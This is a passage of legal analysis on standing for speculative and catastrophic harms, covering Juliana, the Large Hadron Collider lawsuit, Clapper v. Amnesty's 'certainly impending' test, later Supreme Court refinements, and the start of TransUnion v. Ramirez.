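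He also found enough evidence of causation for the plaintiffs to survive summary judgment, though they would still have had to prove it at trial. The United States had produced over a quarter of the world's emissions since 1850, and about a quarter of the fossil fuels extracted in the country came from federal land and waters. In 2013 the Ninth Circuit had rejected a suit over five oil refineries because their effect on the climate was "scientifically indiscernible". The *Juliana* plaintiffs had a stronger argument for causation because they challenged half a century of national policy.

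But challenging so much also made a remedy harder to obtain. According to the plaintiffs' own experts, ending federal support for fossil fuels would not stop their injuries, and stopping them would take something close to the complete decarbonisation of the economy. Hurwitz doubted that any lesser order would help. He also held, "reluctantly", that a judge had no power to order decarbonisation on that scale, because it would mean choosing between public transport, renewable energy and other policies, and then supervising the results for decades.

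Judge Josephine Staton dissented, comparing the government to one that sees an asteroid heading for Earth and shuts down the only defences. In her view, the Constitution does not allow the government to wilfully destroy the nation, and even a partial and temporary reprieve counts as redress when the damage is irreversible. She pointed out that federal judges had supervised the desegregation of schools and the reform of whole prison systems.

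The two judges read *Massachusetts* differently. Hurwitz wrote that slowing emissions had been enough there only because a state was asserting a procedural right, which these private plaintiffs did not have. Staton replied that the procedural right mattered only to whether the EPA would reconsider. Lifson, Bustos and a co-author (2020), writing on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, agreed with her. A contributor to the Volokh Conspiracy blog thought that existing precedent compelled the majority's result.

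Staton's reading fits Stevens's text better, since Stevens discussed the benefits of lower emissions without mentioning the procedural right. But that doesn't settle the case, because Hurwitz's point about judicial power doesn't depend on *Massachusetts*. A judge can check whether a prison is still overcrowded. The plaintiffs also offered a target, cutting carbon dioxide in the air from more than 410 parts per million at the time to 350, but no American court can order the whole world to reach it.

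Hurwitz also wrote that the "dissolution of the Republic" would not be a particularized injury because all citizens would feel it equally. This reasoning matters for any catastrophic risk. It is consistent with *Akins* if he meant the loss of a form of government, but not if he meant the physical destruction that Staton described, because each person who drowns or starves is injured individually, even when everyone else is too.

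The plaintiffs then narrowed their request, asking mainly for a declaration that the government had violated their rights, and the trial judge let them continue. In May 2024 the Ninth Circuit ordered her to dismiss the case, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

### Climate rulings since *Juliana*

In October 2025, Judge Dana Christensen followed *Juliana* and dismissed *Lighthiser v. Trump* in Montana. Twenty-two young people had challenged three executive orders from President Trump that promoted fossil fuels. Christensen accepted that climate change was harming them, but he thought blocking the orders would require him to review a long series of government decisions on energy and climate. The plaintiffs appealed.

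Asking only for a declaration does not solve the problem either. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *G.B. v. EPA* that a declaration cannot establish redressability, because it doesn't force anyone to act.

Six days later, a federal judge in Hawaii applied the same rules to the federal government. Hawaii had announced on April 28, 2025, that it would sue fossil fuel companies in its own courts. The United States sued Hawaii two days later to stop it, arguing that the suit would damage federal energy policy and commerce. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order Granting Defendants' Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026) dismissed the case, mainly because the injury was speculative. The injury depended on what Hawaii would claim, whether it would win, how the companies would react, and whether their reaction would harm federal interests. The United States could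 not name a company that would give up an oil lease or a foreign country that would change its policy. A federal court in Michigan had rejected a similar suit in January.

Being a sovereign did not help the United States. Its prediction also differed from Massachusetts's because each step depended on somebody's choice, while rising water floods low ground whatever anyone decides. The first step had already proved wrong by the time of the ruling. The government had expected Hawaii to try to regulate emissions, but Hawaii's lawsuit, filed on May 1, 2025, accused the companies of deceptive marketing.

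## The suit to stop the Large Hadron Collider

The same court, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, had dismissed a suit over a far larger harm in 2008. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al*, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, two Hawaii residents, sought to stop the Large Hadron Collider, which they thought might destroy the Earth. CERN, a European intergovernmental laboratory, built the collider, a 27-kilometre ring of magnets on the French-Swiss border, to smash subatomic particles together and study the fragments. Wagner and Sancho sued without a lawyer in March 2008, a few months before CERN switched it on.

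The plaintiffs described three ways a collision might cause disaster. It might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the planet. It might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of "strange" matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Or it might create a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole, which could break down the atoms around it.

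Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, a report commissioned by CERN, found "no conceivable danger". They expected any black hole to evaporate almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation, which most physicists believe in but nobody had observed. They also argued that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have already caused similar collisions without destroying the Earth. Over 4.5 billion years, cosmic rays have caused about 100,000 times as many collisions with the Earth, at the collider's energy or above, as the collider would produce over its planned life. But debris from a cosmic ray flies off at high speed, while the collider's debris might be slow enough to stay. So they also pointed to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which have survived even though they are dense enough to trap the fast debris.

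### Two courts, two sets of reasons

Wagner and Sancho relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement before any "major Federal action" that significantly affects the environment. Two American agencies had helped pay for the collider without preparing one.

Judge Helen Gillmor held that the US agencies' help with the collider was not a major federal action. The agencies had contributed $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9%, and an earlier court had found 10% insufficient. She did not count money that the agencies planned to spend later. They also had almost no control over the project. The United States had helped to build 38 of about 1,890 magnets and two of the four detectors, but it had only a non-voting observer's seat on CERN's council.

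The government had also argued that the two men lacked standing, but Gillmor did not need to decide that. She called the dispute "of concern to more than just the physicists" but thought it belonged in the political process. By then the collider had started up and broken down nine days later, according to Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* (2009).

Wagner appealed. The Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) upheld the dismissal, but for lack of standing, in a three-page memorandum that doesn't bind later courts. The judges held that an injury in fact requires a "credible threat of harm", and that Wagner had alleged at most that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences". He was claiming a procedural right, like the neighbour of the proposed dam in *Lujan*, but he still needed a real injury to have standing. The judges did not discuss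 the physics or say what would have made the threat credible.

The court added that Wagner would have lost even if he had shown an injury. CERN had proposed and built the collider and ran it alone, so the destruction of the Earth would be "in no way attributable" to a missing American impact statement. Redressability failed for a similar reason. Nobody had properly served CERN with the lawsuit, so it was not a party, and a ruling against the American agencies would not have stopped the collider. The Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which filed a brief for a group of physicists, made the related point that the project would survive without American money. Both grounds seem right, since CERN could have continued whatever an American impact statement said. *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* reported that the collider was already running at half its full energy by the time of the ruling.

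### A credible danger and a defendant in control

Most of the reasons for dismissal would disappear if an American laboratory owned the collider outright and independent physicists put the chance of it destroying the Earth at 1 in 50,000. The laboratory's conduct would cause the harm, and an order to leave the machine off would prevent it. That order would be much easier to supervise than the one the *Juliana* plaintiffs wanted. If the laboratory were a federal agency, NEPA would probably apply too, but a win under it would only delay the experiment until the agency had written its environmental impact statement.

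The Ninth Circuit's objection to the injury would also weaken, because the judges called the threat speculative, not too widely shared. The Atlantic Legal Foundation had argued that Wagner's injury was not particularized, but the judges did not address this. After *Akins* and *Massachusetts v. EPA*, that argument is weak against a plaintiff who expects to be killed.

Probability would be the hard part. If it were 1 in 50,000, everyone on Earth would face a higher risk of death than the 1 in 200,000 lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer that gave NRDC standing. But NRDC could expect two to four of its members to fall ill, whereas here there would be a 49,999 in 50,000 chance that nobody was hurt. As with the dam above the town, adding plaintiffs would not change that chance. A judge who followed Scalia's footnote in *Lujan* would find that no injury was likely, while one who followed Straub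 in *Baur* would let the severity of the harm make up for its low probability. The defendant's control over the risk has not been enough so far, since federal judges have also dismissed suits over AI risk against companies that run their own systems.

The plaintiffs would also need a law that the laboratory was breaking, and the law professor Eric Johnson looked for one in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), published before the appeal was decided. He was mostly interested in what a judge should do once a case like this got past the preliminary barriers, but he thought a better-prepared plaintiff could have got past some of them. Treaties protect CERN from suits in Switzerland and France, but not in the United States. He argued that an Illinois court could have heard a claim against CERN because a laboratory near Chicago was to process much of CERN's data.

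Johnson preferred a negligence claim. Courts rarely issue injunctions against negligence, because a negligence claim normally requires an injury and a careless person may never hurt anyone. His best precedent is a 1946 appeals court decision, *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co.* A coal company in Kentucky was removing the pillars that held up its mine, and a railway feared that the mountainside would slide onto its track. The trial judge refused an injunction, partly because a slide would kill someone only if it coincided with a passing train. The appeals court reversed, saying that "A court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

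Nobody can take that sentence literally, since running a railway also gambles with human life. The facts of the case also help Wagner less than its language does. The trial judge had found that the ground would possibly, even probably, slip, and the doubt was about what it would hit, whereas the doubt about the collider was whether the dangerous object could exist.

There is also little other law to use against a government laboratory. In a later article, *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, Johnson (2016) found a "curious absence of legal constraints" on American agencies that do risky research, which mostly decide for themselves what risk is acceptable.

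### What a judge can do with the physics

A plaintiff in this position would ask for a preliminary injunction, which stops an activity until trial. Under one version of the test, the plaintiff must raise "serious questions" and show that the balance of hardships tips sharply in their favour. The second requirement is easy to meet when the alleged harm is everyone's death, so the decision depends on whether the questions are serious. A judge may have about ten days to prepare for a hearing on physics, and according to John Ellis, even well-educated physicists from other fields might not follow it.

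Johnson found that the usual ways of evaluating expert evidence all fail in this case. Judges screen such evidence partly by whether other scientists can test the theory, but the decisive test here would be to run the collider. Even a start without incident would prove little, because in some scenarios a black hole would grow unnoticed for years. Judges also consider whether a theory is generally accepted. Particle physicists overwhelmingly accepted that the collider was safe, but the plaintiffs were challenging the judgment of those same physicists, many of whom had careers that depended on the collider.

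General acceptance seems more useful than Johnson allows. Physicists have a professional interest in colliders, but a disaster would harm them too, and finding a real error in the safety case would be a remarkable discovery. Their agreement is therefore some evidence of safety, though a judge should give it less weight than agreement among people with nothing at stake.

Cost-benefit analysis is the other obvious method. Under the usual formula, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. If human extinction is an infinite loss, the expected loss is infinite even at a probability of one in a trillion, but zero at a probability of zero. The formula is therefore useless when nobody can tell which of those probabilities is correct.

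Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, had tried finite numbers in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). He was asking whether Congress or a regulator should shut down an older American collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), and not whether a court should. As Johnson reports the sum, Posner valued the research at $2.1 billion over ten years, the costs at $1.7 billion and human extinction at $500 trillion, and assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster per year:

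$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − (1 in 1 million × $500 trillion) = −$100 million

By this calculation, the collider was not worth running. Johnson replied that slightly different guesses about the research and the value of a life turn the loss into a gain of $1.1 billion. Even changing the ten-year probability alone, from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1.3 million, would turn the loss into a gain, and nobody can estimate such a probability that precisely.

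But Johnson got his $1.1 billion partly by valuing a life at $35,000. Posner had used $50,000, on the theory that people demand little money to bear tiny risks. Johnson rejects that theory because a death is the same loss however unlikely it was. He prefers the more standard $5 million per life. At that value, six billion deaths cost $30 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of them costs $30 billion, ten times his own generous figure for the benefits. The choice of values then matters much less, but the probability remains uncertain.

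### Why the experts might be wrong

Johnson therefore wanted judges to estimate how likely the safety reviews were to be wrong, and he had some good evidence to offer. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, others calculated that if space had extra dimensions, the Large Hadron Collider might make one every second. A CERN panel concluded in 2003 that the black holes would evaporate through Hawking radiation, but in 2004 William Unruh, an authority on the subject, co-wrote a paper calling Hawking radiation an open question. CERN's 2008 review then added the argument from dense stars.

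Johnson unfairly lists the evaporation argument as abandoned. Ellis and colleagues still relied on it and used the stars as a second argument in case it was wrong. Unruh also said that the collider's critics had missed his point. Still, the argument from the stars rested on eight particular white dwarfs, and the observations of five came from a single paper.

The errors in the RHIC reviews are more troubling. One group of physicists calculated that, on one set of assumptions, the chance of catastrophe was below 1 in 5,000, and called this "a comfortable margin of error". They tightened the limit to 1 in 50,000 after Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, pointed out problems with their analysis. These were upper limits, not estimates, but 1 in 5,000 is too high to call comfortable when the Earth is at stake. Three of the four authors also planned to run experiments on the machine. CERN's 2008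 review had a similar conflict of interest. Four of its five authors gave CERN as their affiliation, and Johnson considers the fifth affiliated too. He compares this to a drug company asking its own employees whether its drug is safe.

There is also a mathematical reason to worry about mistakes, which Johnson takes from the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. An expert's figure is the probability of disaster if the expert's argument is sound. The full probability is:

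P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the expert puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion, and the chance that the expert's argument is flawed is about 6 in 100,000, the rate at which life sciences journals retract papers. That is probably too low an estimate of the chance of a flaw. If a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the total probability is about 1 in 16 million, some 60 times the expert's figure. If it would leave only a 1 in a million chance, the total barely changes. An argument that the collider is safe can easily be flawed, which is a reason to distrust very small probabilities, but a judge can't work out the true probability from the possibility of a flaw alone.

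### Johnson's test and the inventive plaintiff

Johnson proposed that judges examine whether the underlying theory is new and changing quickly, whether the particular work is likely to contain errors, whether groupthink or wishful thinking may have affected the scientists, and whether the scientists had something to gain. A problem on any of these points could justify an injunction. Judges can't check the equations, but they are used to deciding whether a witness is careless or biased, and they can order people to hand over documents and testify. He pointed out that investigators blamed NASA's culture as well as a piece of foam for the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. He thought a disaster at the collider was very unlikely and took no position on whether a judge should stop the project, but he wanted a judge to hear the evidence.

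One objection is that an inventive plaintiff could then stop any experiment. Johnson himself worried that frivolous objectors could halt any project too complicated for a layperson to follow, and his test doesn't really solve the problem. Nearly all frontier research uses new theory, and the people who understand it usually work in the field. A plaintiff who alleged extinction would automatically win the balance of hardships, and could then find something suspicious under at least one of the test's four headings. The defendant could also argue that extinction was at stake, citing Stephen Hawking, who called the collider vital if the human race was not to "stultify and eventually die out".

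The test does not require any minimum evidence that the danger is real. A judge could require a mechanism that scientists without a stake in the dispute consider possible, and a reason to think it would be harmful. Wagner could have met part of this requirement, because respected physicists had predicted that the collider might make black holes, but he would have struggled to show that they would be stable and dangerous. The fear that the collider's liquid helium would explode like a small supernova came almost entirely from one blogger and would immediately fail the requirement.

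A judge could also order a short delay for an independent review instead of a shutdown. Kent wanted researchers to agree in advance on limits for acceptable risk and have people with no stake in an experiment check whether it met them. A delay for such a review would disrupt the project much less than cancelling it, so a judge could reasonably order one on weaker evidence. But in federal court the plaintiff must show a credible threat before the judge can order anything, and may be unable to do so without an independent review.

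## Clapper v. Amnesty International and the "certainly impending" test

A plaintiff has a similar difficulty when the defendant keeps evidence of the danger secret. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups expected American intelligence agencies to monitor their calls and emails, but only the agencies knew whether they would. The Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs lacked standing because the harm they feared was not "certainly impending", a strict phrase from Scalia's footnote in *Lujan*. Judges have disagreed since then about how literally to take it.

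### Surveillance under section 702

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 created a special court to approve wiretaps for intelligence purposes. Under the original rules, the government had to apply separately for each target, show probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent, and identify the phone line or other facility it would monitor.

In 2008 Congress added section 702, which drops these requirements for foreigners abroad. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence can authorise surveillance for up to a year, once the special court has approved general procedures for choosing targets and for limiting what the agencies keep about Americans. They don't have to identify the targets to the court, and a target need not be an agent of a foreign power. The agencies may not target Americans, but if a foreign target phones an American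 lawyer, they hear both sides of the call.

The plaintiffs sued on the day Congress enacted the law, arguing among other things that it violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. One plaintiff, Scott McKay, represented Sami Omar Al-Hussayen, a Saudi man acquitted of terrorism charges in 2004, and was helping to defend Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay. McKay regularly phoned and emailed relatives, witnesses and investigators abroad. The government had already intercepted about 10,000 of Al-Hussayen's phone calls and 20,000 of his emails under the older rules. Another plaintiff, Joanne Mariner of Human Rights Watch, tracked down people whom the CIA had sent to countries where they were tortured.

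The plaintiffs claimed two injuries: the future interception of their conversations, and the burden and expense of avoiding it. They had stopped discussing some subjects by phone or email and said they had to travel to talk in person. An expert on legal ethics said the lawyers among them had to take these precautions to meet their duty to protect their clients' secrets.

A trial judge dismissed the suit, but the Second Circuit revived it in *Amnesty International USA v. Clapper* (2011). Judge Gerard Lynch asked whether there was an "objectively reasonable likelihood" that the agencies would intercept the plaintiffs' communications, and thought there was. Adolph Lyons had feared police officers who would be acting outside the law, whereas these plaintiffs feared surveillance that Congress had authorised and wanted the agencies to carry out. They also talked to the kinds of people the agencies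 would want to monitor. The special court was unlikely to block the surveillance, since it had approved 2,081 of the government's 2,082 surveillance applications in 2008.

Lynch found the plaintiffs' spending even easier to deal with, because losing money is an ordinary injury and they had already lost it. He thought the new law had caused the loss unless their fear of surveillance was "fanciful, paranoid, or otherwise unreasonable".

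### Five steps to an interception

The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Alito wrote that an objectively reasonable likelihood was not enough, because a threatened injury must be certainly impending. He then listed five things that would all have to happen before section 702 harmed the plaintiffs:

1. The government decides to target the plaintiffs' foreign contacts.
2. It uses section 702 to do so, and not some other method.
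3. The special court approves the government's procedures.
4. The agencies succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications.
5. The plaintiffs are parties to the communications that the agencies intercept.

Alito considered this chain too speculative. The plaintiffs did not know whom the agencies were targeting. The journalist Chris Hedges had sworn that he had "no choice but to assume" that the government might be listening, and Alito replied that an assumption is not evidence. He was also reluctant to guess how independent decision-makers, including the special court's judges, would decide. He noted that the Court is especially strict about standing when a plaintiff asks it to hold that Congress or the President has violated the Constitution.

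At oral argument, someone suggested that the government could tell a judge in private whether it was intercepting the plaintiffs' communications. Justice Alito answered that plaintiffs had the burden of proving standing, and that such a disclosure would let a terrorist find out whether he was under surveillance by filing a lawsuit. The second point is a good one, but plaintiffs must still prove a fact that only the defendant knows.

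Some arithmetic shows why a list like Alito's is persuasive. Suppose that each step is 80% likely, given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all five happen is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%

So even if each of the five steps is likely, all five together may be unlikely. If the steps were equally likely, each would have to be more than 87% likely for the chance of all five to exceed 50%.

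But Alito gave no probabilities for the steps, and the total depends on them. In 2011 the special court approved 1,674 of 1,676 applications, and the government withdrew the other two. If the third step, the court's approval, is practically certain and the other four stay at 80%, the total is 41%. Dividing an event into more steps also doesn't make it less likely. A commuter gets to work only if the alarm rings, the car starts and the bridge is open, and she still gets there nearly every day.

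A chain can also hide alternative routes to the same harm. Alito's list makes most sense for a plaintiff with one foreign contact. McKay had many, and the government needed to overhear him with only one of them. Suppose that steps 2 and 3 happen either for all of his contacts or for none, with a 64% chance that both happen. For each contact, the other three steps have a combined chance of about 51%, and suppose that this is independent from one contact to the next. With n contacts, the chance that the government overhears McKay at least once is

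0.64 × (1 − 0.488^n)

This gives 33% for one contact, 57% for three and 64% for ten. It never exceeds 64%, because extra contacts don't help if the government isn't using section 702 at all.

The government also had other ways to intercept the same calls. It could use the older rules, ask a foreign intelligence service, or rely on a presidential order that it said covered some surveillance outside the 1978 Act. These alternatives make it more likely that someone will overhear the plaintiffs, but they also weaken traceability, which makes each method harder to challenge. Alito wrote that even if the plaintiffs could prove that an interception was imminent, they could not show that it would happen under section 702.

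This objection has some force, because striking down section 702 would not protect a client whom the agencies could monitor anyway. It is weaker for a client's brother or a former detainee's friend. The older rules covered only foreign powers and their agents, so section 702 exposed these people to surveillance that the 1978 Act had not allowed.

### The price of a plane ticket

Alito also held that the plaintiffs' precautions did not count. They could not "manufacture standing" by spending money to avoid a harm that was not certainly impending. Otherwise, he wrote, quoting a Second Circuit judge, a plaintiff could escape the strict test "for the price of a plane ticket". (In *Lujan*, a plane ticket would at least have been evidence that the two women would travel. It is no evidence of what an intelligence agency will do.)

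He gave two further reasons for doubting that section 702 had caused the spending. The government had monitored McKay's client under the older rules, so McKay already had a reason to be careful. And the plaintiffs had identified only one specific trip, a lawyer's visit to New York to meet other lawyers.

Alito is right that spending money to avoid a harm doesn't make the harm more likely. But people reasonably take precautions against harms that will probably never happen. If a trip costs $2,000 and a leak would cost the client $50,000, the trip is worth taking whenever the chance of interception is above 4%. A careful lawyer would then pay for the trip, and the money would be gone even if nobody ever listened. Under Alito's rule, this expense counts as an injury only when the interception is certainly impending, and in that case the plaintiff doesn't need the expense to show an imminent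 injury.

The Court had been more generous three years earlier in *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010). Farmers who grew conventional alfalfa, a crop used as animal feed, feared that bees would carry pollen to their fields from genetically engineered plants. The Court let them sue, partly because they would have to pay to test their crops whether or not any contamination occurred. Alito distinguished the case by its evidence that growers were already planting the engineered seed in all the major seed-producing areas and that the bees had a range of at least two to ten miles. Predicting where bees would fly also did not require guessing at anyone's intentions. The more important difference is that the farmers could find out where their neighbours were planting, while McKay could not find out whom the government was targeting.

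### Footnote 5

Alito qualified the strict test in a footnote. He conceded that the Court's cases "do not uniformly require" a plaintiff to show that the harm is literally certain. Some had asked only for a "substantial risk", which might lead a plaintiff to spend money reasonably on avoiding the harm. To the extent that this standard was relevant and different, he wrote, the plaintiffs failed it too, because their chain of inferences was too long. (He also misnamed his own test, calling it "clearly impending".)

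The footnote makes the rest of the opinion hard to apply. "Certainly impending" sounds like a probability close to 100%, while a substantial risk could be far lower. A doctor who tells a patient that an operation carries a substantial risk of death might mean 10%. If the plaintiffs' chance of interception was 33%, they clearly failed a test of near-certainty but may have passed a test of substantial risk. Alito also never explained how a "substantial risk" could be more demanding than the "objectively reasonable likelihood" he had just rejected.

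The footnote also affects whether plaintiffs can base standing on what they spend on precautions. If a substantial risk of harm is enough for standing, so is money reasonably spent to avoid that harm, and the rule that plaintiffs cannot manufacture standing by spending money applies only to smaller risks. Lower courts have since disagreed over what *Clapper* requires of people whose personal data has been stolen, and judges have also applied the decision to suits over AI.

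### Breyer's dissent

Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought the interceptions were as likely as most future events that people predict using common sense. The plaintiffs had strong reasons to discuss terrorism suspects with people abroad, and the government had strong reasons to listen. It had done so before, on a large scale, and it had the technology. Breyer acknowledged that one can always imagine a special circumstance that would prevent a likely event, such as a chemical that keeps the streets dry in pouring rain, but he argued that the party relying on such a circumstance should have to show that it exists.

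Justice Breyer argued in dissent that the Court had never used the word "certainly" in the sense the majority gave it. In a 1923 case, the Court had said that a certainly impending injury was enough, but it had not said that a plaintiff needed one. In *Lujan*, the phrase concerned when two of the plaintiff organization's members would travel. In other cases, the Court had asked for a "realistic danger", a "reasonable probability" or a "genuine threat".

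Most of his examples were of ordinary disputes that courts hear without much fuss:

- Homeowners say that unlawful dam-building has put their houses at high risk of flooding. Breyer doubted that a judge would turn them away because the risk was 60% and not 90%.
- A merchant who promised to send wheat to the United States threatens to load it onto a ship for India. The buyer can sue at once, although the ship might still turn round.
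- Landlords in San José challenged a limit on rent increases that would cause tenants hardship. The Court let them sue without proof that they planned such increases, that tenants would object, or that the city's officials would side with the tenants.

The landlords are the best comparison to the Clapper plaintiffs because their injury also depended on a series of decisions by other people, and in their case the Court had not counted those decisions.

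Breyer's own standard was something like a "reasonable probability" or "high probability" of harm. This fits the dam and the wheat, but not all of the cases he cited. In *NRDC*, for example, each member's added risk was below 1 in 100,000, which is not a high probability. His dissent therefore helps someone facing a likely harm more than someone facing a small chance of a terrible one.

Breyer also concluded that the government would probably intercept at least some communications of at least some of the plaintiffs. That alone would not satisfy *Summers*, which requires that a particular plaintiff be at risk. But the evidence about McKay was strong enough that Breyer didn't need to combine the plaintiffs' risks.

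### What the agencies were doing

In June 2013, just over three months after the decision, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described a programme called PRISM, in which the agency used section 702 to collect emails and other communications from companies such as Google and Microsoft. That August the government declassified an October 2011 opinion by the special court. According to the opinion, the NSA was collecting more than 250 million internet communications a year under section 702.

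The second, third and fourth of Alito's steps were therefore happening on an enormous scale while the case was before the Supreme Court. The disclosures did not prove that the agencies had targeted McKay's contacts or listened to McKay, so a judge who insisted on evidence about a particular plaintiff could still have dismissed the suit. But the disclosures support Breyer's approach of asking what an agency with this power and motive would probably do.

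They also weakened one of Alito's reassurances. He had written that the ruling did not shield section 702 from review, partly because the government must notify anyone against whom it uses the resulting evidence in court, and that person can then object. But prosecutors gave no criminal defendant such notice until October 2013, after officials reconsidered their policy.

The new information did help one later plaintiff. In 2017 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the foundation that runs Wikipedia challenge the NSA's collection of data from internet cables. The foundation alleged that it had more than a trillion international communications a year, travelling by every major route, so the NSA could hardly avoid collecting some. The same court ended the case in 2021 because the NSA could not have defended itself without exposing state secrets.

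### Two wordings, and other people's choices

A year after *Clapper*, Justice Thomas wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014). An anti-abortion group wanted to put up a billboard accusing Steven Driehaus, a congressman, of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion". The billboard company refused because an Ohio law prohibited certain false statements in political campaigns, and the group challenged the law.

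Thomas wrote that a future injury may suffice if it is "certainly impending" or if there is a "substantial risk" that it will occur. SCOTUSblog's *Susan B. Anthony List, Clapper footnote 5* noted that this addressed confusion *Clapper* had created about whether the older, looser standard had survived. The looser standard had survived, and plaintiffs could now cite the main text of a unanimous opinion for it. But Thomas did not say how large a substantial risk must be.

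He didn't need to, because the threat was fairly plain. According to SCOTUSblog's summary of the ruling, *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the challengers had described particular statements they planned to make in future elections, which the law arguably prohibited. One challenger had already faced a complaint. The group also controlled the first step in the chain of events, since it could decide to speak. *Standing*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, objected that this reasoning favours groups that campaign in election after election over people who care about only one.

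In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the alleged harm depended entirely on what other people would do. The government planned to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. New York and other states argued that some households with noncitizens would not respond, and that the undercount would cost the states federal money. The government replied that those households would be breaking the law out of an unfounded fear of how officials would use their answers. Roberts, writing for a unanimous Court on this point, held that the states had standing because people would probably react predictably, even if unlawfully.

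The evidence in *Department of Commerce v. New York* was much stronger than in *Clapper*. Noncitizen households had historically responded to the census at lower rates, and undercounting them by just 2% would cost some states federal funds. It is also easier to predict how many of several million households won't respond than what one official will do. New York didn't have to know which households wouldn't respond, because its loss depended only on the total. So the Court's reluctance in *Clapper* to guess about independent actors seems to apply mainly where the plaintiff has no record of how such actors behave.

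The Court extended this approach in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025). It let fuel producers challenge the EPA's approval of California's clean-car rules because carmakers would predictably sell more petrol-burning cars without those rules.

### *Bost* and the unpredictable election

The justices returned to footnote 5 in *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2026). Illinois counts postal votes that arrive up to two weeks after election day if voters posted them in time. Congressman Michael Bost argued that this broke federal law. He had won his last election with 75% of the vote, and he did not allege that late ballots would favour his opponent. Seven justices held that he had standing, but for two different reasons.

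Roberts, writing for five justices, held that a candidate has a personal stake in lawful vote-counting whether or not the rule hurts his chances. He wrote that if the organisers of a 100-metre race extend it to 105 metres, all the runners suffer, even those who would finish strongly. He did not want judges to forecast elections. If candidates had to show a substantial risk of losing, many would have to wait until just before the vote or even after it, when a court's intervention does the most damage.

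Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, instead based standing on the cost to Bost's campaign of paying people to watch the count for two extra weeks. She considered this a reasonable way to avoid a substantial risk that officials would accept invalid ballots. Roberts objected that, under her approach, a candidate who paid his poll watchers a penny would have standing but one who used volunteers would not.

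Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissented. She thought that all voters share the interest in a fair count and that Bost, like the *Clapper* plaintiffs, was spending money to guard against a danger he had not shown to be real. She wrote that substantial risk had been the Court's standard "for decades" and was "not especially exacting".

*Bost* did not change the wording of the test. Barrett still defined an imminent injury as one that is certainly impending, yet all three opinions quoted *Clapper*'s footnote 5 as good law. The majority now says directly that spending on precautions counts toward standing if it is meant to avoid a substantial risk of some separate harm. *Clapper*'s strict sentence about manufactured standing therefore has a recognised exception, though the justices disagreed about whether Bost's own spending qualified.

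Roberts's reasoning is harder to reconcile with *Clapper*. The Court in *Clapper* treated the difficulty of predicting what the agencies would do as a reason to dismiss the case, whereas Roberts in *Bost* treated the difficulty of predicting what voters would do as a reason not to require a prediction. He could do so because he identified an injury, competing under unlawful rules, that did not depend on who won. He limited the holding to candidates who challenge vote-counting rules, so a plaintiff whose only injury is the feared event still has to show that it is likely enough.

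## TransUnion v. Ramirez and damages for risk

Unlike the plaintiffs in *Clapper*, who wanted a court to stop a surveillance programme, the thousands of people suing in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) wanted money. TransUnion had labelled them as possible terrorists in its files. The Supreme Court held that most of them lacked standing, because a risk that has not yet caused harm can support an injunction but not, by itself, damages. It also held that Congress could not change this by giving people a right to sue.

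### A credit check at a car dealership

On February 27, 2011, Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, with his wife and father-in-law to buy a car. The dealer ran a credit check, and a salesman told Ramirez that Nissan would not sell to him because he was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought the car in her own name, and Ramirez cancelled a trip to Mexico.

TransUnion, one of the three big American credit bureaus, had produced the report. Since 2002 it had sold businesses an extra service that checked customers' first and last names, but no other information, against a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. An earlier jury had punished the company for matching Sandra Jean Cortez, born in 1944, with Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in 1971. The jurors added a handwritten note to their verdict urging TransUnion to completely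 revamp its practices. TransUnion then began to require identical names and to call people a "potential match", but it still didn't compare birth dates.

Ramirez sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. If a company wilfully breaks the law, a consumer can recover between $100 and $1,000 without proving any loss, plus punitive damages (an extra sum meant to punish). Ramirez represented a class of all 8,185 people to whom TransUnion had sent a letter like his between January 1 and July 26, 2011. Both sides agreed that during those seven months TransUnion had sent businesses credit reports containing the alert for only 1,853 class members.

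The jury awarded each of the 8,185 class members $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, or more than $60 million in total. The Ninth Circuit reduced the punitive damages to $3,936.88 each, which lowered the total to about $40 million, but agreed that every class member had standing.

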